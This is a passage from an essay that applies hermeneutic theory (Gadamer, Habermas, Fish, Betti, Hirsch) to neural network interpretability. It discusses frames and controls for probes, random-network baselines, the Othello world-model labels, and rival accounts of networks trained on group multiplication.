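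On this view, prejudices make understanding possible because they give a reader questions to ask. Someone with no expectations about the letter would have no reason to ask about the payment. Gadamer accepted that other prejudices mislead, so he needed a way to tell the two kinds apart. He first wrote that only distance in time could do this, since people rarely notice the assumptions they share with everyone around them, but he later changed "only" to "often". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hans-Georg Gadamer* suggests that the exchange between reader and text is a better way to distinguish them, because a prejudice becomes visible when something in the text doesn't fit it.

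A reader, however, can notice a misfit only by expecting the parts of a text to fit together. Gadamer called this expectation the anticipation of completeness, the presumption that a text forms a coherent whole. If two sentences of the letter contradict each other, the finder should first suspect a misreading, and should give up the presumption and conclude that the writer was confused only after other readings have failed.

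Like the principle of charity, this presumption is riskier with a network, because training rewards good outputs whether or not the parts that produce them form a coherent whole. It may still be worth making, as it was for the neuron that responded to both cats and cars, in which Cammarata later saw a shared V shape. But researchers who make it need to decide beforehand what would persuade them to give it up.

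### Habermas and the distorted tradition

Jürgen Habermas, a German philosopher and social theorist, agreed with Gadamer that everyone starts from a tradition. But in a 1967 review of *Truth and Method* and in later essays, he objected that Gadamer trusted tradition too much. People can agree because some of them have power over the rest. If that power has also shaped their language, they may talk without difficulty, sincerely agree, and still be wrong in a way none of them can notice. Habermas called this systematically distorted communication.

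More conversation won't help, because the distortion affects the terms people would use to discuss it. Habermas took psychoanalysis as his model for a remedy. An analyst listens for what the patient means, but also has a theory of how certain experiences damage people's ability to say what they mean. Habermas wanted critics of ideology to have a similar theory about society, so that they could explain how a false agreement came about.

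Gadamer replied that the critics have prejudices too, and that no one can criticise a tradition from outside all traditions. He also thought the comparison with psychoanalysis failed. Patients go to an analyst because they want help and accept that the analyst knows more, but other citizens have not put the critic of ideology in that position. He did not think he had recommended obedience either. In his view, people recognise an authority because they judge that it knows better, and they keep a tradition alive only by changing it to suit new situations.

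Gadamer is right that the critic has no neutral standpoint, but his reply doesn't tell members of a group how to discover an error they all share, which was Habermas's problem. Interpretability researchers are better placed to discover such errors than the citizens Gadamer and Habermas had in mind. They can do it without superior insight, by building a network that certainly lacks what they are looking for, applying their usual methods to it, and seeing whether they "find" it anyway.

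### Black and white, mine and yours

The clearest case of a better frame comes from the network that learned Othello, a game in which two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must enclose at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the mover's own, and the enclosed discs change colour.

In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small language model on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. The model received only the names of the squares played, such as C4, with no rules or description of the board, and had to predict a legal next move. Its top prediction was illegal 93.29% of the time before training and 0.01% of the time after.

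The researchers' probes classified each square as black, white or empty. A linear probe, which can only compute a weighted sum of the activations, misclassified more than 20% of the squares at every layer, little better than the 27% to 29% error of linear probes on an untrained network. A nonlinear probe, itself a small network, had an error as low as 1.7% on the trained network but above 25% on the untrained one. The trained network therefore seemed to represent the board, and Li and colleagues concluded that it did so in an essentially nonlinear form.

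Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, used the same network and changed the labels. They asked whether a disc belonged to the current player ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), so that black discs count as "mine" on one turn and as "yours" on the next. A linear probe was now almost always right:

| Probe | Labels | Best accuracy at any layer |
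|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear | Black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

Simple algebra shows why the labels matter so much. For an occupied square, let m be 1 if the disc is "mine" and −1 if it is "yours", and let t be 1 if the current player is black and −1 if white. The disc's colour is then m × t, where 1 means black and −1 means white. If the network stores m and t separately, a linear probe can read the colour only if there are numbers a, b and k that make am + bt + k positive for every black disc and negative for every white one.

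A disc is black when m and t are both 1 or both −1, so a linear probe needs a + b + k > 0 and −a − b + k > 0. Adding these gives k > 0. A disc is white when m and t differ, so the probe also needs a − b + k < 0 and −a + b + k < 0. Adding these gives k < 0. Since k can't be both positive and negative, no linear probe can tell black from white in all four cases. A nonlinear probe can, because it can in effect multiply m by t.

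This also explains the linear probe's 75% accuracy. According to Li and colleagues, always answering "empty" is right about 53% of the time, so recognising every empty square and guessing the colour of the rest at random would be right about 53 + 47/2 = 76.5% of the time. The linear probe had probably learned to detect empty squares and almost nothing about the colours. The nonlinear probe had learned to detect which player owned each disc and convert that into a colour, though nobody had intended this.

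Other evidence supports the new labels. When Nanda and colleagues added a square's "mine" vector to the activations, the network predicted moves that suited the changed board, averaging 0.10 errors per position, compared with 2.72 without the change. The same vector turns a disc black on black's turn and white on white's, which makes sense only if the network represents ownership. The researchers also found that some attention heads, which bring in information from earlier moves, drew only on the current player's moves, and others only on the opponent's.

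Nanda and colleagues warn against "projecting our preconceptions". Human players see black and white discs, so those labels seemed obvious. In hindsight, "mine" and "yours" are just as sensible, because the rules are the same for both players. But another preconception helped, because anyone who expected networks to represent features as directions had a reason to keep looking after the first linear probe failed. The case involved both of Gadamer's kinds of prejudice, and nobody could have confidently told them apart before the experiment.

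The right choice of labels might make any representation look linear. Nanda and colleagues imagine a network that calculates the force of gravity and has a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. The neuron represents distance nonlinearly but squared distance linearly, and Newton's law uses squared distance. They conclude that what counts as a natural feature may depend on the observer. This conclusion is a bit too strong for Othello, because "mine" and "yours" come from the rules of the game rather than from a search for labels that would fit, and the attention heads follow the same division.

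The new frame made only part of the network intelligible. Under it, one would expect the network to work out the board first and then the legal moves. From about the middle of the game, however, the correct moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the correct board. Nanda and colleagues suspect that the network also has simpler methods for late positions, where most of the empty squares are legal moves. Changing the represented board still changed the network's predictions in those positions, so it seems to use several methods at once. Someone who presumed, with Gadamer, that the whole is coherent would have expected a single method.

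Later work has mostly supported and extended the linear reading. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that a linear probe succeeds even on a single-layer Othello network. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) criticised the earlier methods and reported what it considers more direct evidence that models ranging from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5, when trained on the game, learn the layout of the board. Researchers have also probed for other concepts. Nanda and colleagues could read which discs a move had just flipped, and *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) added probes for whether a player had just played on a square.

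### A reading list that became a poem

In the summer of 1971, the American literary theorist Stanley Fish taught two classes in the same room in Buffalo, New York. For the first, on linguistics and literary criticism, he wrote a reading assignment on the blackboard as a column of authors' names: Jacobs–Rosenbaum, Levin, Thorne, Hayes and Ohman, the last with a question mark because he wasn't sure how to spell it. The second class had been studying English religious poetry of the seventeenth century. Before they came in, Fish drew a frame around the names and wrote "p. 43" on it. He told the students it was a religious poem of the kind they had been reading.

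The students interpreted it without difficulty. They saw its shape as a cross or an altar. "Jacobs" suggested Jacob's ladder to heaven, with a tree in place of the ladder, since *Rosenbaum* is German for "rose tree". The rose tree suggested the Virgin Mary, whom Christian writers often call a rose without thorns, and "Thorne" suggested the crown of thorns. "Ohman" might be "omen", "oh man" or "amen".

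In *Is There a Text in This Class?* (1980), Fish argues that the students' way of looking produced the poem's features, rather than the features leading them to recognise a poem. They had been told it was a poem, so they looked at it as they had learned to look at poems. He thinks all reading works this way. Even someone who sees an assignment has learned what one looks like by belonging to what he calls an interpretive community.

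Fish answered the objection that these names are unusually rich in biblical associations by saying that his students could have done the same with any list, and he reported similar results at other universities. But he didn't give similar students a real but unfamiliar poem and several lists of names, then ask judges who didn't know the source of each text to score the readings. That comparison would matter most to someone deciding whether to trust such a reading. If readings of the lists scored as well as readings of the poem, a rich and coherent reading would be no evidence that there was a poem to read.

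### Features in networks that have learned nothing

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) made a comparison of this kind for sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They made versions with random weights of language models from the open Pythia family, which had 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Then they trained autoencoders on the activations of the original and the randomised models.

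They scored the resulting features with a common automatic method. A language model, Llama 3.1 70B, writes a description of each feature based on pieces of text that activate it. The same model then uses the description to judge whether the words marked in other texts are the ones that activate the feature. A high score means that the description predicts where the feature is active.

For the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped. The method can give low scores, since they fell almost to chance when the researchers replaced the input with fresh noise at each word, so that a word no longer had a stable representation. The gap between trained and randomised versions was also clearer in the smallest model, and Bricken and colleagues had earlier found that such scores distinguished the two versions of a one-layer network.

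A random network can yield readable features because of its input. Suppose the vector for a piece of text is the sum of a few entries from a dictionary, x = Dz, where the columns of D are the entries and most of the numbers in z are zero. If a layer multiplies x by random weights W, the result is Wx = (WD)z. The dictionary is now WD, but z is unchanged, so the same few entries are active. An autoencoder can find them even though the network has learned nothing. Real networks also contain nonlinear steps, and Heap and colleagues have some evidence that these make the activations sparser still, but they leave open which effect matters more.

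The labels on the random networks are better in one respect than the students' reading of the names. A description saying that a feature responds to the word "river" may well be true, and anyone can check it. But it would be a mistake to infer that training had taught the network something about rivers. The score supports a claim about what a feature responds to, but people had used it as a sign of learned computation.

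Heap and colleagues also found a difference between the trained and randomised models when they measured how widely a feature's activations spread over different tokens. In the trained models, the spread grew in later layers, as one would expect if features became more abstract. In the randomised models, features mostly stayed tied to one or a few tokens. They argue that a good average score doesn't prove that autoencoders find more than such token-bound features in trained models, but they don't claim that autoencoders find nothing more.

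The result fits Habermas's worry quite well. The same model wrote and judged the descriptions, and both steps assumed that a feature can be described by what activates it, so their agreement could not test that assumption. The random networks provided a test, and the algebra then explains how the misleading agreement could arise, which is the kind of explanation Habermas wanted.

### The dead salmon

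In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain whose activity seemed related to the people's emotions. A scanner measures activity in so many places that some will match almost anything by chance, and the researchers had deliberately left out the correction for this.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar results from several methods for studying networks and proposes a test. Researchers choose a score, such as a probe's accuracy, and calculate it for the trained network. Then they repeat the whole analysis on B randomised networks and count how many of them, r, score at least as well. The probability of doing this well with a random network is then estimated as

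p = (1 + r) / (B + 1)

If none of 20 random networks matches the trained one, p is 1/21, or about 0.048. If three match it, p is 4/21, or about 0.19, and the finding is unconvincing however accurate the probe seemed.

The paper applies the test to BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Probes could tell positive film reviews from negative ones far better than chance at every layer, but the test could not distinguish the trained BERT from 100 randomised copies at any layer. A random network preserves a good deal of information about which words a review contains, and that may be enough for the probe. The probe's success therefore doesn't show that BERT computes sentiment, though BERT may still contain information about it.

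The same test can also partly confirm a frame. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found in 2024 that probes could read the latitude and longitude of places from a language model's activations. In the paper's repetition with a small Pythia model, a probe on the embeddings (the vectors that represent words before any layer processes them) accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. After randomised layers, this fell to about 38%. After trained layers, it was slightly higher than after randomised ones, and by the last layer the difference was far too consistent to be chance. The trained layers therefore contribute to the "map", but most of the information about location was already in the embeddings.

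Researchers have to choose the random network to suit the question. If they randomise everything, they learn whether training mattered at all. If they keep the trained embeddings, as in the test with places, they learn what the later layers add. The choice is part of a frame, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends that researchers report it.

### Which sentences the interpreter reads

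The choice of texts or pictures, such as the pet pictures behind the toy network's "cat neuron", belongs to fore-having. This choice is easy to overlook because interpreters usually make it before interpretation seems to start.

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, looked for the sentences that most strongly activate each neuron in BERT's final layer. In a collection of questions from the website Quora, the top sentences for neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia, they described historical events and began with a date. In novels, they described people pulling things out of bags and pockets. Someone who used only one of these collections would have had a convincing label for the neuron, but a different collection would have led them to a different label.

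To see how general this was, the researchers asked annotators to look for patterns in sets of ten sentences without telling them how the sentences had been chosen. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets that most activated a neuron, compared with 14% of the random sets. But they also found one in 82% of the sets for random directions in activation space. Across four collections, the neurons had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns each.

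Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this mainly by the geometry of the activations. Sentences with similar content lie close together, and each collection occupies its own region. The ten sentences furthest along any direction are therefore likely to be close together and similar in content, even if the direction represents nothing. The similarity is real, but it comes from the sentences' closeness rather than from the neuron. In another collection, the furthest sentences lie in a different region, so they share a different pattern.

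Some of the patterns may not have been real either. One annotator found 23 patterns in 40 sets, while another found 40 patterns in 25 sets. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute some of the patterns to an annotator's overactive imagination, which fits Fish's account of interpretation.

They also looked for words that become steadily more or less common as a neuron's activation rises. Within a single collection, 23% to 30% of the neuron-word pairs they checked showed such a trend. Only 1.9% showed it in all four collections, which is still far more than chance would produce. So a few relationships do hold across different texts, but a researcher could identify them only by testing more than one collection.

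BERT is small and old, and the "neurons" here are single entries in the vector that sums up a sentence. Cammarata studied hidden neurons, for which the illusion may be weaker. But the result for random directions is a useful warning for any study of neurons. If the annotators had looked only at neurons, 80% would have seemed like good evidence that neurons have meanings.

### Whether understanding networks needs new words

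In the Othello case, researchers interpreted the right data with the wrong concepts. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that this problem is general. Their premise is that people and machines divide up the world differently. If so, existing words will usually be a poor fit for what is in a network, and researchers need new words (neologisms) for the machine's concepts.

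Hewitt and colleagues use the example of a neuron that OpenAI reported in 2017 and named after sentiment, because its activation was a fairly good indicator of whether a text was positive or negative. They would give its concept a separate name, "sentiment" with a subscript M for "machine", to remind people that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways they have yet to discover. People are more likely to think they already know what the neuron does if it has a familiar name, especially since researchers like to find human concepts in networks.

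Hewitt and colleagues also want words at a useful level of detail. A list of every weight is too detailed to reuse, and a remark such as "this chess program doesn't mind losing pieces for a better position" is too vague to predict much. Words that stay in use in ordinary language lie in between, and people can combine them with other words. In earlier work they discuss, Lisa Schut and others extracted chess concepts from the program AlphaZero that human experts didn't have, and taught them to four leading grandmasters. This is good evidence that a machine can have a concept that is new to people and that people can learn it.

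Hewitt and colleagues also tried the idea on language models. They add a new word to a model's vocabulary and adjust only that word's vector, leaving the model's weights unchanged, until the word has the desired effect in a prompt. One word controls the length of answers and another their variety. A third stands for what the model itself treats as a good answer, and they used it to study what those answers are like.

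Hewitt and colleagues largely grant the objection that existing words are enough because people can always describe a new thing with a longer phrase, but they point out how awkward it would be to talk about houses without the word "house". This is a good argument that new words are convenient, but it supports the claim in their title much less well, since people can still understand something through an awkward description.

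The Othello network is a difficult case for the stronger claim too. Researchers made its board readable by switching to the ordinary words "mine" and "yours". A new word for "the network's way of representing colour" might have delayed them by giving a name to their puzzle. A neologism can become another dormitive virtue if people stop once they have it. It helps if it prompts them to look for cases in which the neuron's activity doesn't match the sentiment of the text.

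Gadamer would also have asked how anyone learns the new word. The grandmasters learned AlphaZero's concepts by studying positions, using the chess knowledge they already had. In his terms, they widened their horizon, the range of what they could see from where they stood, rather than exchanging it for the machine's.

### Controls for a frame

A frame reveals something about a network only if the network could have failed to fit it. Researchers can test this directly with random networks. The frame for sentiment in BERT also fits networks that have learned nothing, whereas Nanda and colleagues found that a linear probe on a randomised Othello network got no more than 37% of the squares right. Researchers can similarly test claims about neurons against random directions, and labels against new collections of text.

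Even a frame that passes may describe information that the network doesn't use, so researchers still need interventions, preferably ones whose results would be surprising if the network didn't use that information. Li and colleagues made the Othello network represent boards that can't occur in any legal game, and its predictions fit those boards, with an average of 0.06 errors compared with 2.59 without the change. The network could not have learned the right answers for such positions from its training games.

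However, that success came from reading the discs as black or white. The nonlinear probe had also done far better on the trained network than on the random one, so the older frame passed both tests. It described something real, but in terms that made the network look more complicated than it was. Researchers can use controls of this kind to detect a frame that creates its own results, but not to establish that a frame which passes is the best available. For that, they need to compare it with a rival, and in this case someone had to think of classifying discs by whose they were instead of by colour.

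## Criteria for a valid interpretation

Researchers who have two workable frames for the same network, as they did for the one trained on Othello, must decide which gives the better account. Readers face the same decision whenever two competent people disagree about a passage. An interpretation is valid if the evidence supports it better than it supports its rivals. Hermeneutic theorists have proposed several ways to test this, some of which work only for things that have an author.

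### Betti's canons

The jurist Emilio Betti gave interpreters four rules, which he called canons. Two concern the object and two concern the person who interprets it:

- Autonomy: take the meaning out of the object, by the object's own standards, and don't put one in.
- Totality: follow the hermeneutic circle between the whole and its parts.
- Actuality: retrace the author's thinking in your own mind, with the help of your own experience.
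- Attunement: bring your outlook into harmony with what the author is conveying, even if you dislike it.

Someone might find a letter about a payment in a dead relative's desk. Calling the payment a gift because a gift would reflect better on the family would break the canon of autonomy. According to *Operational Hermeneutics*, Betti thought no one could fully recover another person's meaning, because no two people have had the same experiences, but that our shared humanity lets us recover a good deal of it.

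The canons warn against common mistakes, but they are less help when two people have followed them and still disagree. Hirsch rejected canons altogether. He thought that every interpretation starts as a guess and that nobody can give rules for guessing well, but that people can compare the guesses methodically afterwards.

### Hirsch's norm and his four tests

Hirsch needed a standard for judging whether guesses were right or wrong, so that he could compare them, and he chose what the author meant. He distinguished this meaning from significance, which is the relation between the meaning and a person, a situation or anything else. Mantzavinos quotes Hirsch's example of Matthew Arnold, who publicly attacked his own poem *Empedocles on Etna*. The poem's significance for Arnold had changed, but its meaning had stayed the same, since otherwise he would have had nothing to repudiate.

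The philosopher Gary Madison objects in *A Critique of Hirsch's Validity* that Hirsch first decided that validity requires a fixed object and then made the author's meaning into one. This objection is serious for poems but has much less force for a trained network, whose weights stay the same whoever studies them. The distinction between meaning and significance is therefore useful here even without an author. A direction in activation space can become very important to a safety team overnight because of a news story, although what it does in the network has not changed.

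Hirsch (1960), in *Objective Interpretation*, gave four tests for a reading:

- Legitimacy: the public norms of the language in which the author wrote must permit it.
- Correspondence: it must account for each linguistic component of the text.
- Generic appropriateness: it must suit the kind of text this is. A reader shouldn't look for the hints and allusions of casual talk in a scientific paper.
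- Coherence: the parts, on this reading, must make sense together.

He called the test of genre "highly presumptive", because interpreters can easily mistake the kind of text they are reading. Gerhart's *Generic Studies* (1977) illustrates this with Jonathan Swift's *A Modest Proposal*, which recommends that the Irish poor sell their babies as food. Readers at first take it for a serious pamphlet. She cites Wayne Booth's analysis, in which most readers are thoroughly suspicious by the seventh paragraph and all should recognise the irony by the ninth. They discover that they had the genre wrong because the text stops meeting their expectations.

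Several readings of a difficult text usually pass the first three tests, so interpreters have to choose between them by coherence. But Hirsch used an eight-line poem to illustrate that what seems coherent depends on the context a reader assumes, and that readers tend to assume the context that suits their reading.

### Brooks and Bateson on Wordsworth

In "A Slumber Did My Spirit Seal", the speaker remembers thinking that a girl or woman was beyond the reach of time. In the second stanza she is dead and can't move, hear or see. The poem ends with her "Rolled round in earth's diurnal course, / With rocks, and stones, and trees".

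The critic Cleanth Brooks found these lines horrifying. In his reading, the speaker had thought of her as a thing that time could not touch, and now she is a thing, which the earth whirls about with other lifeless objects. F. W. Bateson read the same lines as a magnificent climax in which she has joined the life of nature and is more alive than before.

Both readings are coherent, use ordinary senses of the words, and account for every line. René Wellek, another critic, had held that the most inclusive interpretation is the most correct, which would suggest combining the two. Hirsch argued that they can't be combined, because she can't be inert matter and part of a living whole in the same sense.

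Hirsch concluded that a critic has to work out the most probable context by reconstructing the author's outlook as far as it bears on the poem. He wrote that Wordsworth was somewhat pantheistic at the time and probably regarded rocks and trees as deeply alive. Bitter irony didn't fit what we know of Wordsworth. Hirsch therefore judged Bateson's reading more probable, although he thought Bateson had overstated it.

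Hirsch regarded every such verdict as a judgement of probability. He didn't put it in a formula, but one makes the logic clear. For two readings A and B:

odds of A against B, given the words = odds beforehand × (probability of the words if A) / (probability of the words if B)

If a poet who meant what Bateson describes were as likely to write these eight lines as one who meant what Brooks describes, the fraction would be 1. The lines would not change the odds, and the choice between the two readings would depend entirely on the critic's prior view of Wordsworth.

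Hirsch's view of Wordsworth was rather thin. Pettersson, in *What Interpretive Divergence Can Teach Literary Semantics*, points out that Hirsch offered very little biographical evidence and misdated the poem to 1799. Wordsworth most likely wrote it in the last months of 1798. Hirsch also credited Bateson with reconstructing the poet's outlook, which Bateson had not done.

Better evidence exists, but it doesn't all support the same reading. Pettersson cites two other works by Wordsworth. In "Tintern Abbey", from July 1798, a spirit "rolls through all things", and in a passage of *The Prelude* from about the same time as the disputed poem, the young skater seems to see the earth turn. On this and other evidence, he prefers a qualified version of Bateson's reading. Hall, in *Wordsworth's "Lucy" Poems*, doubts that Wordsworth was characteristically a pantheist. Even if he was, Hall argues, this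 poem is a special case, because Wordsworth wrote it during a bleak winter in the German town of Goslar, along with several other poems about death. Hall finds neither despairing irony nor pantheistic affirmation in it.

Critics who agree that context should decide can still disagree about which context counts. Bateson's reading is more likely if they consider what Wordsworth usually thought about nature in those years, but Brooks's or Hall's becomes more likely if they consider what he was writing about that winter. They also can't test a reading by having Wordsworth write the poem again without the rocks.

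### Whether people test interpretations or argue for them

The Norwegian philosopher Dagfinn Føllesdal argued in 1979 that interpreters use the hypothetico-deductive method, as natural scientists do. They propose a hypothesis, deduce consequences from it using other assumptions, and check whether the consequences are true. In Mantzavinos's version, the evidence can include the author's own remarks, other works, rhythm or the frequency of certain words. Interpreters compare rival hypotheses against this evidence and judge them by whatever aims they have, such as truth. Hall and Pettersson both proceed roughly like this. For example, if Wordsworth thought of nature as alive when he wrote the poem, his other poems from those months ought to show it.

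The method has a known weakness, which Oliver Scholz raises as an objection to using it in interpretation. Evidence that supports a hypothesis also supports that hypothesis with any compatible claim added. The lines from "Tintern Abbey" fit the hypothesis that Wordsworth thought nature was alive, but they fit equally well the hypothesis that he thought nature was alive and was afraid of horses. Scholz therefore wants interpreters to accept whichever hypothesis best explains the evidence. Mantzavinos replies that people disagree about what makes an explanation the best, and he relies on critical discussion to expose the irrelevant additions.

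Ricoeur agreed with Hirsch that interpreters judge probabilities, but he compared interpretation to legal argument. Two lawyers working from the same statute and facts have to answer each other's points, and an exception can defeat an argument that seemed secure. Interpreters likewise have to show that their reading is more probable than another, which is harder than showing that it is possible. Ricoeur also noted that the comparison has a limit, because a legal dispute ends when appeals run out and the state enforces the decision, while critics can always reopen a dispute over interpretation.

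Madison goes further in *The Hermeneutics of Postmodernity* and denies that people test interpretations at all. He thinks they argue for them, and he lists ten principles they appeal to when they do. For example, a reading should take account of an author's whole work, deal with questions the text raises, and suggest further research. Nobody can apply these principles mechanically, just as a judge can't apply a law without interpreting it, and no crucial experiment will decide between two readings.

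The dispute over Wordsworth's poem fits Madison's description well. Researchers who study neural networks are in a better position because they can intervene on the network, and so can look for an experiment whose result would be likely under one interpretation and unlikely under the other. They still have to argue about how much a given result matters.

### What remains without an author

Without an author, two of Betti's canons and Hirsch's norm have nothing to apply to. Some of the other criteria carry over directly, and some only as loose analogies:

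| Criterion | Does it need an author? | Counterpart for a network |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy (Betti) | No | Faithfulness to what the network computes |
| Totality (Betti), coherence (Hirsch) | No, though an author makes it safer to expect | An account of how the parts combine |
| Actuality and attunement (Betti) | Yes | None |
| The author's meaning as norm (Hirsch) | Yes | None, but the network's computation is also something fixed to be right about |
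| Legitimacy (Hirsch) | It needs a public language | Loosely, the account may use only operations the network can perform |
| Correspondence (Hirsch) | No | Completeness |
| Generic appropriateness (Hirsch) | It needs shared conventions | Loosely, an expectation about the kind of algorithm |
| Testing consequences (Føllesdal) | No | Prediction under intervention |
| Argument between rivals (Ricoeur) | No | Comparison by explanatory virtues |

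Interpretability researchers arrived at their standards independently. In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues set out three influential standards when they explained how the small language model GPT-2 completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". A proposed circuit is faithful if it performs the task about as well as the whole model. It is complete if it includes everything the model uses for the task, and minimal if it includes nothing else.

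Suppose either of two neurons is enough to produce the right answer, and a researcher's circuit contains only one of them. The circuit is faithful in the sense that it gives the right answer on every input. But when the researcher switches that neuron off, the circuit fails, while the network still answers correctly using the other neuron. Wang and colleagues therefore tested completeness by removing the same components from the circuit and the network and comparing how much each one's performance fell. In GPT-2, some components did take over when the researchers disabled the ones that normally performed the task.

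Hirsch's tests don't include minimality. They require a reading to cover every part of the text but allow it to say more. Minimality partly answers Scholz's problem. If a researcher adds an idle component to a correct circuit, the circuit performs as well as before, but the addition is exposed because it can be removed without loss. Minimality doesn't rule out unsupported claims in the description, however, so a researcher can still claim too much about a minimal circuit.

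For such cases, Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer a longer list of virtues in *Evaluating Explanations*, drawn from four traditions in the philosophy of science. A Bayesian asks how plausible an explanation was before seeing the data and how well it predicts them. Thomas Kuhn wanted theories to be accurate, consistent, broad in scope, simple and fruitful. In another tradition, explanations are judged by whether they appeal to general laws. The physicist David Deutsch prefers explanations that are hard to vary, meaning that changing any detail would ruin them. "Neuron 1 responds to cats and cars for no particular reason" is easy to vary, since one could add boats to the list without changing anything else in the account.

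Like Madison's principles, these virtues can conflict, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't give a formula for weighing them. The best way to find out how much they help is to try them on a network that careful researchers have disagreed about.

### Networks that combine shuffles

There are six ways to rearrange three cards in a row, A, B and C, counting the one that leaves them in place. Doing one rearrangement after another always gives one of the same six, and for each rearrangement, one of the six undoes it. Mathematicians call a set with an operation like this a group, provided it also makes no difference how one brackets a sequence of three. The order of the rearrangements can matter. Swapping the first two cards and then moving the front card to the end turns ABC into ACB, but doing these in the opposite order gives CBA.

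Multiplying two shuffles means doing one after the other. The group of all shuffles of five cards, S5, has 120 members, so there are 120 × 120 = 14,400 pairs to multiply. Researchers have trained small networks to do this. Each network receives two shuffles, x and y, and scores every possible answer. It has a single layer of hidden neurons, each of which adds a number that depends on x to a number that depends on y. The neuron outputs this sum, or 0 if the sum is negative.

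In 2023, Bilal Chughtai and colleagues explained these networks using matrix representations. A representation assigns each shuffle a matrix, a square grid of numbers, so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for the combined shuffle. If three cards sit at the corners of an equilateral triangle, their six shuffles are the six ways of turning or flipping the triangle so that it fits its original outline, and a 2 × 2 matrix describes each one.

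On their account, the network turns x and y into matrices and multiplies them. For each possible answer z, it then multiplies the result by the matrix that undoes z and adds up the numbers on the diagonal. For the triangle, this sum is 2 if nothing has moved, −1 for a turn and 0 for a flip. The sum is therefore highest when undoing z cancels the combined shuffle, which happens only if z is the right answer.

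In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained the same kind of network on the same task and came to a different conclusion. They first looked at the weights and activations and noticed that a neuron's input from one of the shuffles took only a few distinct values. Hirsch thought there were no rules for making this sort of guess. Each value corresponded to a coset. For example, sorting the six shuffles of three cards by which card ends up last gives three cosets of two shuffles each.

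In a simplified version of their mechanism, the network does shuffle y first and then shuffle x. Let p be the place to which y moves card A, and let q be the place from which x takes the card that it puts last. Card A ends up last exactly when p = q. One neuron can compute p − q and another q − p. Since neurons output 0 for negative sums, both output 0 when A ends up last, and one of them is active otherwise. When either neuron is active, the network raises the scores of answers that put A somewhere else. With five cards there are 25 combinations of a card and a place, and together they identify every shuffle.

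Stander and colleagues backed their account with interventions and wrote that they had completely reverse-engineered the network. They also acknowledged the disagreement and said they found it extremely hard to be confident of a conclusion, even for such a simple and well-understood task.

### What each account left out

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, found that both accounts were right about individual neurons. The triangle shows how this is possible. If its centre is at height 0, its corners are at distance 1 from the centre and one corner points directly right, then the corners are at heights 0, 0.87 and −0.87. A neuron's input from x could be the height at which one particular corner ends up after the shuffle.

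This input takes three values, each for two of the six shuffles, so a researcher who sorts the shuffles into cosets will find that the input is constant on each coset. The height is also a weighted sum of the numbers in the shuffle's matrix, so a researcher who looks for representations will find one. Wu and colleagues proved that a function with both properties must have this form.

Neither earlier account explained how the neurons work together. Chughtai and colleagues didn't explain how neurons that can only add and set negative sums to zero multiply matrices. Under the table's loose version of legitimacy, their account still has to explain this. The coset account includes an explicit mechanism but not the values that the neurons should use. In the example above, if the three places had the values 1, 1.01 and 3, p − q would be almost 0 for some pairs in which A isn't last, and the network's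 output would often be uncertain. The coset account also leaves out the bias, a fixed number that the network adds to each score. Hirsch would have said that the account fails the test of correspondence because it doesn't account for this component of the text.

Wu and colleagues' own account starts from a set of vectors that the matrices only rearrange, as turning or flipping the triangle rearranges its corners. For the main representation of S5, the set is five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. The network has at least one neuron for each of the 25 ordered pairs of these vectors, and every neuron measures "height" along the same direction.

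If all the pairs are present and the direction is the same throughout, the contributions add up to something simple. The score for an answer z then depends only on

x⁻¹ z y⁻¹

where x⁻¹ is the shuffle that undoes x. This combination leaves the cards alone exactly when z is the right answer. An idealised network of this kind therefore treats all 14,400 pairs alike, and if it gets one of them right it gets all of them right.

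The account also explains a fact it wasn't designed to explain. S5 has two related representations of the same size, and Chughtai and colleagues had observed that networks learn one of them much more often. Wu and colleagues found that the smallest suitable set has 5 vectors for the common one and 10 for the rare one, so a full circuit needs 25 neurons for the common one and 100 for the rare one. In Kuhn's terms this is fruitfulness, and it supports the account more than finding another neuron that fits would.

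Stander and colleagues' interventions were weaker evidence for the coset account than they had seemed. Wu and colleagues repeated them on a network for which they knew the account could not hold, and the results were qualitatively similar. If an experiment comes out much the same whether or not an account is true, the likelihood ratio is close to 1. A failed prediction would still have counted heavily against the coset account.

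### From an account to a proof

Wu and colleagues wanted a test that would give strong positive evidence. They adopted a method that Jason Gross, a co-author of the study, and others had published earlier in 2024 for small networks that find the largest of four numbers. The idea is that someone who understands a network should be able to prove something about its performance with less work than trying every input.

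The researchers write a program that takes the network's weights and the account, and returns a percentage that the network's accuracy can't be below. It has four steps:

1. Use the account to build an idealised network that follows it exactly.
2. For each pair of shuffles, find the margin by which the idealised network prefers the right answer to the best wrong one.
3. Calculate the most by which the differences between the real and the idealised network could reduce this margin.
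4. Count the pairs for which the margin is larger than the possible reduction.

Suppose the idealised network gives the right answer a score of 10 and the best wrong answer a score of 7. If the differences can reduce this margin of 3 by at most 2, the real network must get that pair right. If the researchers can show only that the reduction is at most 4, they have not proved that the network gets the pair right, even if it does.

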